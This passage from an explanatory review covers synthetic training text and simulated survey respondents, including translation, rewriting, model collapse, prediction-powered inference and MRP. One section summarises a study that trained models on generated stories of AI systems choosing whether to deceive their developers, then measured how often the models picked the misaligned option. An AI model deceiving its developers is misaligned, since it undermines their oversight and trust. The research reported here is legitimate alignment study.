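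The English pages came from a stricter quality selection than the native ones, so, as Idahl and colleagues point out, source quality could explain the whole gain. Many of the benchmarks are translations from English. On Norwegian tasks written by Norwegians, the native models did better at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster. When people compared the models' writing, they preferred the native model in five of six languages, although half of the 482 judgements concerned Swedish. The researchers trained no models on the languages with the least native text, which gain the most text from translation. In Maltese, the translated corpus is 182 times the size of the largest comparable native one.

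Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, measured how well models predict 200 million tokens of unseen native text, which is a more relevant test for describing what people write. They trained models with 124 to 774 million parameters on Indonesian and Tamil. Training on translations first and native text afterwards worked best. Tamil models trained this way with 2.5 billion native tokens predicted native text better than models trained on 5 billion native tokens alone.

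Translations helped less with recognising toxic messages, which depends more on local norms. In Indonesian, models trained only on translations scored 9 to 10 points below models trained on native text. Further training on native text narrowed the gap to between 3.5 and 6.4 points.

Neither study measured opinions. Suppose the 1,000 documents of the running example are all in a scarce language, and a developer adds 1,000 documents translated from English, 10% of which contain a yes. The training text then has 420 yes answers in 2,000 documents, so a model that learns it perfectly gives 21%, further from the true 50% than the 32% without translations. Training on native text last should move the answer back towards 32%. Tagging the translated documents might have the same effect.

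### Rewriting real documents

A developer can also prompt a model to rewrite existing pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common versions, which turn a page into either clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia or questions and answers.

Rewriting existing text seems to work better than generating new text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), documents that a model wrote from scratch gave worse results than every kind of rewriting. But rewriting doesn't make up for poor sources. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese, found that rewriting was most effective on text that had already been carefully selected. In *DataOrchestra* (2026), two earlier rewriting methods did poorly on their own, but both did better than training on raw text alone when half of the rewritten text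 was replaced with well-filtered raw text.

For a scarce group, rewriting documents is an alternative to showing the model the same 50 documents 19 times. The wording changes, so the model has less opportunity to memorise it, but the subjects stay the same. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports that rewritten documents vary in style but cover very similar topics, and suggests this may be why adding more of them helps less and less.

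Rewriting also removes the group's own way of writing. Velasco and Roque simplified the English text before translating it, and the result contained 9.6 million different words instead of 12.7 million. Models trained on it were worse at predicting native text. In one example, the simplifying model turned the idiom "his bark is worse than his bite" into "This person is grumpy, but he won't hurt you." A developer who wants to predict how older adults write would lose phrases like this.

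### Writing from personas

To generate persona text, a developer describes a person and asks the model to write as that person would. The descriptions can include real data. *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days* (2025), which simulates users of a health coaching program, took its persona statistics from health studies because personas generated by a model alone may over-represent English speakers and people who are very active online.

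As with simulated survey answers, giving each group its correct share of the text does not fix errors in the text itself. An error in training text affects every later use of the model, not just one survey result. Practitioners interviewed for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) reported difficulty generating data that accurately depicts members of underrepresented groups. Filling a known gap always requires assumptions about what is missing, and *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) notes that these are often contestable.

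### Starting from interviews or archives

Interviews bring in facts that no corpus contains. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that the interview study mentioned earlier covered 1,052 people in the United States. Agents given only demographic facts reached about 70% normalised accuracy, compared with 85% for agents built from interviews. The 15-point difference roughly measures what the interviews added.

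A developer could generate any amount of text from such transcripts, but it would still describe 1,052 people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), the researchers recruited them from an online panel that people join by choice. They set quotas for demographic groups, but these don't correct for unrecorded differences between people who join such panels and people who don't.

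Archives can play the same role for people who are no longer alive. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of historical text ending in 1913. When they taught it to follow instructions, they allowed only responses that used the vocabulary of the historical source documents, to keep out later language.

A cheaper method is to train an existing model briefly on period text. According to *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), about 200 passages and $29.50 were enough to make a commercial model imitate the style, but readers could still tell its output from real passages. Neither method adds people who left no documents, and *Chronologic* (2026) warns that a model may also make the surviving documents seem more alike than they are.

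### Generators do worst where text is scarce

A generator is most useful in languages that already have a lot of text. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, had ten models write prompts and responses in Arabic, Czech, German, Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish, and trained smaller models on that text. They scored each generator on the quality of its text and on how much the smaller model improved. Across the six languages, this score had a rank correlation of 0.886 with the language's share of Common Crawl.

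The correlation rests on only six languages. Part of the score measures how probable the text is under the smaller model, which also learned mostly from web data, so some of the correlation may come from that model and not the generator. Using a larger generator didn't reliably help. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters ranked ninth of ten, behind a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion.

For languages with very little text, Miranda and colleagues recommend combining generated text with targeted collection of real data. In *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?*, Kamath and Vajjala (2025) trained models in 11 languages to find the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Training on 100 human-labelled examples gave better results than training on up to 5,000 model-written ones. The generators date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. Further training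 on synthetic examples sometimes made an existing model for a related language worse.

### Training on a model's own output

Synthetic text can also enter the next generator's training data, either because developers add it or because crawlers collect it from the web. Researchers call the resulting damage model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. In the best-known work on it, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that indiscriminate training on generated text makes rare events vanish and narrows the model's behaviour, according to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026).

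Suppose one document in 1,000 expresses a rare opinion. A model that has learned the frequencies perfectly writes 1,000 new documents, and the next model learns only from those. There is a 37% chance that none of the new documents expresses the opinion, and after five rounds of this there is a 73% chance that it has disappeared permanently. Real generators probably lose it sooner because, as Stoltz and colleagues note, synthetic text tends to converge on the most typical patterns.

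If the developer keeps the 1,000 real documents in every round, the opinion can't disappear from the training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that adding each round's synthetic text to the real data, instead of replacing the real data, limits model collapse.

As of 2026, researchers disagree about how much synthetic text is safe. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that even a small proportion of it can cause collapse. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that 0.1% can be enough to stop a model from improving. By contrast, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* cites a study of over 1,000 models in which a mixture with about 30% synthetic text made training substantially faster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues from a simple mathematical model that keeping even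 1% real data changes the outcome.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The proofs concern simplified models, often over many rounds, while the 30% result concerns the speed of training. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the size of each round's sample, as well as on repetition. When the goal is to describe a population, rare opinions matter most, and an average score can hide their loss. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes language models that stay fluent while becoming less factually accurate.

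### Invented stories about AI systems

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how added documents change what a model predicts about a kind of agent, in this case an AI assistant. The researchers had language models write news articles, stories and textbook chapters in which AI systems face a choice, such as whether to deceive their developers. In one set the systems chose the cooperative ("aligned") option, and in the other the harmful ("misaligned") one. Each set made up about 1% of the training text of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers then asked the base models to answer as an AI assistant and counted how often the models picked the misaligned option.

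| Training text | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| With aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |
| Ordinary text after removing discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |

Neither set of documents recorded what AI systems do, and the researchers could generate either version on request. A model trained on synthetic text therefore learns the author's picture of a group, whether or not that picture is accurate. A developer who believes that 90% of older adults would say yes can train a model to agree, but its agreement isn't evidence that the belief is true.

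The size of the effect is harder to predict. The misaligned documents had little effect on the questions they covered and none on the others, perhaps because ordinary text already contains many such stories. After post-training, the model trained on them chose misaligned options less often than the model trained without them. The experiment used about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question covered, probably far more than a developer would write about one survey question. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with documents about a human group.

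### Deciding whether to use synthetic text

The most important test is whether the synthetic text helps a model predict real text by the group. The developer holds out documents by authors whose work the generator never used, then compares how well they are predicted by a model trained on real and synthetic text and by one trained on the same real documents with weights. Testing on documents that the generator started from would make the synthetic text look better than it is. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026), which studies tabular data, identifies this kind of leak in the usual check and argues that synthetic data can't be used to establish its own validity.

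Average loss isn't enough to judge synthetic text, because better predictions of grammar can hide worse predictions of opinions. Suppose each held-out document by an older adult has 100 ordinary tokens and one answer word, and training on synthetic text lowers the loss by 0.01 on each ordinary token. If it also moves the predicted share of yes answers from the correct 70% to 90%, the average loss on the answer word rises from 0.61 to 0.76. The total loss still falls by about 0.85 per document, so the developer should score the answer words separately.

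A second test compares variety of wording. *Recycling the Web* (2025) counts the distinct word pairs in equal numbers of real and synthetic documents, and found fewer in its rewritten text than in raw web text. The count needs adjusting when document lengths differ, since longer documents contain more pairs. Text with varied wording can still lack content. In *ContinuousBench* (2026), text that a model generated under strict privacy protection kept the style and structure of the original corpus but lost specific facts. A developer should therefore also compare the range of subjects and opinions.

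Members of the group can catch errors that neither test detects. DeRenzi and colleagues had native-speaking linguists rate the naturalness of synthetic sentences in ten African languages and check the grammar, the words and the English translation. Eight of the languages scored above 5 out of 7 for naturalness. Miranda and colleagues had a native speaker of Tagalog, one of the researchers, rate 50 texts from each of three generators without knowing which had written them. The generators' average scores for cultural accuracy ranged from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 5. One rater is too few to show whether members would agree, and people who volunteer to review may differ from the rest of the group.

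Reviewers also judge one document at a time. All 900 synthetic documents in the running example could pass, because many real older adults would say yes and no single document shows that the yes rate is 90% instead of 70%.

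## Correcting and testing against a small sample of real people

Asking 50 randomly chosen older adults would expose this error. If 70% of all older adults would say yes, a sample of 50 usually lands within about 6.5 points of that figure, so a model's estimate of 90% would look too high. A researcher can also use the sample to correct the model's estimate, by measuring the model's error on the sample and subtracting it from the estimate. This method is called rectification.

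### Subtracting the model's error

Suppose a researcher has a register that lists the age, sex and region of 10,000 adults. A model answers a question once for each adult, using a persona prompt with these details, and 62% of its answers are yes. The researcher then asks the same question to 100 people drawn at random from the register. Fifty answer yes, but the model answered yes for 60 of these 100 people. The model's yes rate was 10 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 10 = 52%.

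Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write this as

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃) − (1/n) Σ (f(x) − y),

where f is the model's answer for a person and y is that person's own answer. The first sum runs over the N people in the register and the second over the n people in the sample. The formula makes no assumption about how good the model is. If a worse model overstated the share by another 10 points, both terms would rise by about 10 and the estimate would stay the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already knew the formula as the difference estimator.

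The model's quality does affect the precision. With 10,000 simulated answers, the first term hardly varies by chance, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the individual errors, f − y. If these have a standard deviation of 0.45, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.45/√100, or 4.5 points. When half of the people say yes, their answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the human sample alone has a standard error of 5 points. A survey without the model would need 100 × (0.5/0.45)², or about 123 people, to reach 4.5 points, so using the model improves precision as much as surveying about 23 more people.

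Even this takes a fairly good model. An error standard deviation of 0.45 means the model is right for roughly 79 of the 100 people. If it were right for only 70, the standard deviation would be 0.54, and the corrected estimate would be only as precise as a survey of 86 people, so the researcher would do better to ignore the model.

A later refinement, PPI++, avoids this loss by giving the model's answers an adjustable weight λ:

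estimate = average of y − λ × (average of f in the sample − average of f in the register).

At λ = 1 this is the formula above, and at λ = 0 it is the average of the human answers. The researcher chooses the λ that minimizes the estimated variance. In the example the best value is about 0.6, which gives 50 − 0.6 × (60 − 62) = 51.2%, and the model adds as much precision as about 52 extra respondents instead of 23. With many simulated answers, the effective sample size at the best λ is n/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the model's answers and the people's answers, 0.59 in the example. With a correlation of 0.35, the model would add only as much precision as 14 extra respondents per 100.

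All of this works only if the 100 people come from the same population as the register and the model was not trained on their answers. If people who agree to answer differ from those who refuse in ways nobody recorded, rectification moves the estimate towards the wrong figure, as weighting does.

Rectification also corrects only one number and leaves the model unchanged, so a new question needs new human answers. A correction for the whole population can also be wrong for groups within it. Suppose the 62% came from 90% for older adults and 34% for younger ones, but the true figures are 70% and 30%. Subtracting 10 points from each gives 80% and 24%. The error for older adults falls from 20 points to 10, but the error for younger adults grows from 4 points to 6. The researcher could correct each group separately, but with about 50 people in each, both corrections would be less precise.

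### How much the model adds in real surveys

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested rectification on three US survey questions. One asked people what they had eaten in the previous 24 hours, to estimate average energy intake. The other two, from a Pew panel, were about living standards and the Supreme Court. Four models answered for each participant, and the researchers used 100 human answers for the correction. The table gives the error as a percentage of the true average, across the three questions.

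| How the model produced its answers | Error of the model alone | Error after correction | Respondents the model was worth, per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographic details | 56% | 4.3% | 4 |
| Prompt with a persona written from past answers | 51% | 5.4% | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the same survey | 35% | 2.8% | 2 |
| Fine-tuning on other opinion polls | 86% | 3.5% | 1 |

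The correction removed most of the error, mainly because of the 100 people's answers. The weight the method gave the model, λ, averaged 0.15 for the diet question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. At 0.05, the estimate is almost the plain average of the human answers. When the researchers fixed λ at 1, giving the model full weight, errors of 7% to 19% remained, and the estimates were less precise than the human answers alone, as if 32 to 43 of the 100 people hadn't taken part.

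Krsteski and colleagues applied the overall correction for the diet question to seven groups. The error fell for six of them but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%.

The largest gain was 14 respondents per 100, for the diet question with personas, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and real answers. Other studies report similar figures. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, raising the effective sample size to 11,275 at most, a gain of about 13%. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared six ways of simulating individual respondents, using prompts and fine-tuning. The correlations with the real respondents ranged from 0.12 to 0.37 on a measure of how well people tell true information from false. By the formula above,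 the best method would be worth 16 extra respondents per 100 and the worst about one.

Better models may raise these figures, but Hullman and colleagues doubt that they can rise without limit, because people often answer the same question differently when asked again. They also ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to measure the model's error would be just as happy with those answers alone. Often the researcher would be, since someone who can afford 100 interviews can usually afford 107.

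A survey with many questions can get more precision from the same number of human answers by dividing them unevenly among the questions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) argues that the value of one more human answer depends on how much the model's errors vary from person to person, rather than how large they are. A model that places everybody exactly one point too high on a five-point scale is inaccurate, but a handful of answers would be enough to correct it. The method therefore collects more human answers on the questions where the errors vary most. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.45 on one question and 0.15 on another, and the budget is 400 answers. Splitting them 300 to 100 gives the same total precision as 500 answers split evenly.

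The researcher has to guess these standard deviations before asking anybody. The method predicts them from an archive of earlier questions that both people and a model have answered. A bad prediction wastes some of the budget but doesn't bias the corrected estimates, at least in large samples.

### Training the model on survey answers

A researcher can also fine-tune the model on human answers instead of correcting its answers afterwards. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) collected 3,229 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, with the answers of 22 groups defined by traits such as region, education and party. Each training example paired a group with a question. The loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the group's real distribution of answers and the model's probabilities for the options.

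As in ordinary pretraining, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in its data. Here those frequencies come from a group's survey answers, so they don't depend on how much its members publish. Every group supplied the same number of examples, so no group dominated the training.

The researchers fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested them on about 500 Pew questions from other survey rounds. They scored each set of predictions by its Wasserstein distance from the real answers. Giving every option the same share scored 0.178. The best prompt for each model scored between 0.138 and 0.173, and the fine-tuned versions scored between 0.094 and 0.106. A fresh draw from the real respondents scored 0.031, which is roughly the best any method could do.

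The gains carried over to 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, with distances 39% to 42% smaller than those of the best alternative. They also carried over to groups absent from training. None of the 22 training groups was defined by age, yet the smallest model's distance for people aged 65 and over fell from 0.195 to 0.115. That is still far above the 0.013 that a new sample of respondents that age would give.

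More data would improve the models only slowly. Training on a quarter of the questions produced 72% to 78% of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that one of their models would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07. Because Pew publishes its results, the models' pretraining data may include some of the test answers, which would make both the prompted and fine-tuned versions look better than they are.

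Fine-tuning on these polls did not make a model safe to use without correction. The model in the last row of the table above was trained on the same dataset and had an average error of 86%. Most of this came from the diet question, where its error was 181%, which is unsurprising because it was trained on opinions. On the two opinion questions, its errors were 45% and 33%, about the same as the 48% and 31% from a simple demographic prompt.

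### Dividing human answers between training and correction

The same human answers can't be used both to train a model and to correct its estimates. A model trained on 100 people's answers will make smaller errors on those 100 than on other people, so a correction measured on them would be too small.

Krsteski and colleagues took 1,000 human answers to the diet question and tried five ways of dividing them between fine-tuning and rectification, with 10% to 80% going to fine-tuning. They repeated each division 100 times. The error was lowest with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for rectification. Giving fine-tuning 40% or more made the estimates more precise on average but increased the error and the variation between runs. They recommend reserving 60% to 80% for rectification, though they expect the best share to vary with the data and the budget.

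At λ = 1, using 200 of the 1,000 answers for fine-tuning is worthwhile only if the remaining 800 then give an estimate at least as precise as all 1,000 would without it. For that, fine-tuning would have to reduce the standard deviation of the model's errors by about 11%, for example from 0.45 to 0.40.

When the researcher wants a model for many later questions rather than one accurate figure, Krsteski and colleagues instead recommend using all the human answers for fine-tuning. The later estimates are then not guaranteed to be right.

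### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Long before language models, survey researchers used multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) to get more out of a small sample. Before the usual post-stratification, MRP estimates each group's answer using data from the other groups as well as its own.

Suppose a sample contains five men over 70, and four of them say yes. The direct estimate for such men is 80%, but its standard error is about 20 points. If 50% of the whole sample say yes, a multilevel model places the estimate somewhere between the two figures:

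estimate = w × 80% + (1 − w) × 50%, with w = v / (v + s²/n).

Here v is the variance of the true shares between groups, s² is the variance of individual answers within a group, and n is the number of people sampled from the group. If groups typically differ from the average by 15 points, v is 0.0225. With s² = 0.25 and n = 5, w is 0.31 and the estimate is 59%. If the sample had 50 such men, again with 80% saying yes, w would be 0.82 and the estimate would be 75%. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The model also estimates v from the data, so it pools more when groups look more alike.

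A real multilevel regression pulls each group towards what the model predicts for people with its characteristics, not towards the overall average. The version that Kim used in a comparison on a Korean media survey is

log odds of yes = α + β × sex + effect of the age band,

with partial pooling of the age effects. It can produce an estimate for men over 70 even if the sample contains none, because women over 70 provide information about the age effect and younger people about the difference between the sexes.

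### Simulated respondents against older methods

Kim compared simulated respondents with this kind of model. The study treated the full results from the survey's 8,675 participants in 2024 as the truth and measured how close each method came with only 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 of them. The main analysis covered six yes/no questions about the use of services such as YouTube and messaging apps, for 14 groups defined by sex and age band. Kim tested ten methods on the same 200 random draws at each sample size, including direct estimation, MRP, reuse of the previous year's results, and two ways of using language models' answers for a set of Korean personas.

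MRP did best at every sample size among the methods that used only the current sample. Its average error for a group fell from 8.8 points with 50 respondents to 3.0 with 800, while direct estimation's fell from 13.0 to 4.7. With 100 respondents, MRP was about as accurate as direct estimation with 384. Kim had predicted that direct estimation would catch up between 200 and 400 respondents, but it was still behind at 800.

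With 50 respondents, simulated answers corrected for bias using the sample were about as useful as multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). Their advantage over direct estimation shrank as the sample grew, and by 400 respondents they were less accurate, because some of their bias remained regardless of sample size.

Reusing the previous year's survey gave an error of only 3.7 points without any new respondents, and beat everything else with samples of 50 and 100. That survey had 9,699 participants, and it did worse than MRP when Kim cut it to the same number. Media habits may also change more slowly than opinions, which would favour last year's results. A recent full survey is still the better starting point for anyone who has one.

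Simulated respondents are more useful for groups that the sample missed altogether. To test this, Kim removed one group at a time from the sample and scored each method's estimate for the missing group. The table gives the average errors with 50 respondents, for panels simulated by Google's Gemini and the Korean model EXAONE.

| Method | Average error for the missing group (points) |
|---|---|
| MRP with the Gemini panel as a covariate | 8.3 |
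| EXAONE panel, corrected for bias | 9.5 |
| Stronger version of MRP | 9.9 |
| MRP with the EXAONE panel as a covariate | 10.3 |
| MRP | 11.1 |
| Simulated panel as a starting point, updated with the sample | 14.4 |

The last method failed because a sample without the group can't update that group's starting point. Its error was still 14.4 points with 800 respondents, worse than giving every group the sample's overall average. The bias correction did better because it carries over the error measured on the other groups. With 50 respondents it beat MRP in 92.5% of draws, short of the threshold set in advance, and MRP was clearly ahead from 400 respondents up.

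A covariate is a predictor in the regression, like sex. When the panel's estimates are used as a covariate, their overall level doesn't need to be right. If the panel overstates the use of some service everywhere but ranks the groups correctly, the regression estimates from the observed groups how much weight to give that ranking. The Gemini panel reduced MRP's error for missing groups at every sample size, by 2.8 points with 50 respondents and 0.9 with 800. The EXAONE panel reduced it by less than a point. Kim added these combined methods after seeing the main results, so the findings are exploratory, and they come from one survey.

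None of the personas was under 19, so they could not represent teenagers. The simulated answers for the group aged 10 to 19 differed by 7.5 points from those of real 19-year-olds, of whom there were only 75, and by 12.9 points from those of real people aged 18 and under.

### Testing a correction

Many researchers first show that a model reproduces some human results and then use it where no human results exist. Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate" and consider it unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis. It requires that the test questions and the new ones be absent from the model's training text, and that the model's errors be unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing. Both conditions are hard to establish, and the second can fail even when errors are rare. In a simulation they describe, labels with 90% accuracy led to 95% intervals that contained the true value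 only about 40% of the time. Tests can catch many failures of these conditions but can't prove that either one holds.

A researcher should hold out whole groups, as Kim did, because a method that just repeats its starting point looks fine as long as every group has respondents. Removing men over 70 while keeping women over 70 is a fairly easy version of this test. Removing everyone over 70 is harder and closer to describing a population that left no text, but Kim didn't try it.

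Comparisons should also use several sample sizes. Testing only at 50 respondents would have shown the corrected panel performing as well as MRP, and testing only at 800 would have shown it doing worse than plain direct estimation. Researchers need to know the range of sizes over which a method helps and whether their own budget falls within it.

Simulated answers can match the real average but not the real spread. Hullman and colleagues list several studies in which simulated answers varied less than real ones, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Differences between groups need a separate check, because a model's answers can move closer to everyone's without distinguishing the groups. Suh and colleagues tested this by prompting for one level of education and comparing the output with the real answers of people at every level. If the model uses the label, its output should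 be closest to the answers of the group named in the prompt, and further from those of groups whose education differs more. The original model's output did not follow this pattern, but the fine-tuned model's did, even for the four of six levels that were missing from its training.

Memorised survey results can make any of these tests too easy, so the best test questions are ones that people first answered after the model's training cutoff. According to Hullman and colleagues, a review of 53 studies found only one that compared a model with people on new material. When new questions aren't available, a researcher can list every question of interest, collect human answers to a random sample of them, tune the prompts on some of those answers and measure the error on the rest. The measured error then applies to the listed questions, even if the model has memorised some of the answers, but not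 to others.

Every result should be compared with that of a trivial method. For their three questions, Krsteski and colleagues tried repeating each person's answer from the previous day for diet and picking answers at random for the opinion questions. These methods had an average error of 24%, lower than that of any of the four uses of a language model without correction. Other useful comparisons are an even split over the options, the last available survey and, most importantly, the human sample by itself.

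Such baselines deserve as much care as the new method. Stoltz and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers that claimed to solve a class of equations faster with machine learning; 60 of them had underreported how well the standard methods performed. Tests should also count false positives, the effects that appear in the model's answers but not in people's. In the largest replication that Hullman and colleagues describe, covering 156 experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced a significant effect in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

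Both the estimates and their intervals need testing. In the Korean data, MRP's 95% intervals contained the true figure 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. The larger samples made the intervals narrower but did not remove the model's bias. A researcher can measure how often the intervals contain the true figure only on questions or groups with known answers. If the intervals are too narrow there, the researcher should widen them elsewhere.

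Finally, the researcher should decide on the analysis before seeing the results. Someone who can try several models, a dozen prompts and any value of λ will find a combination that matches a small human sample by luck. A written plan would name the model version, the prompt, the rule for choosing λ, the groups to report and how large a difference would count as an improvement. Kim registered such a plan in August 2026, after a pilot on the same data. Of its seven predictions, one held in full, four held in part and two failed. The central prediction, which held only in part, was that simulated respondents would do better for missing groups than both MRP and a simpler pooling method that ignores age and sex. Under the rule fixed in advance, they won 10 of the 40 comparisons, all against the simpler method, and lost 22.
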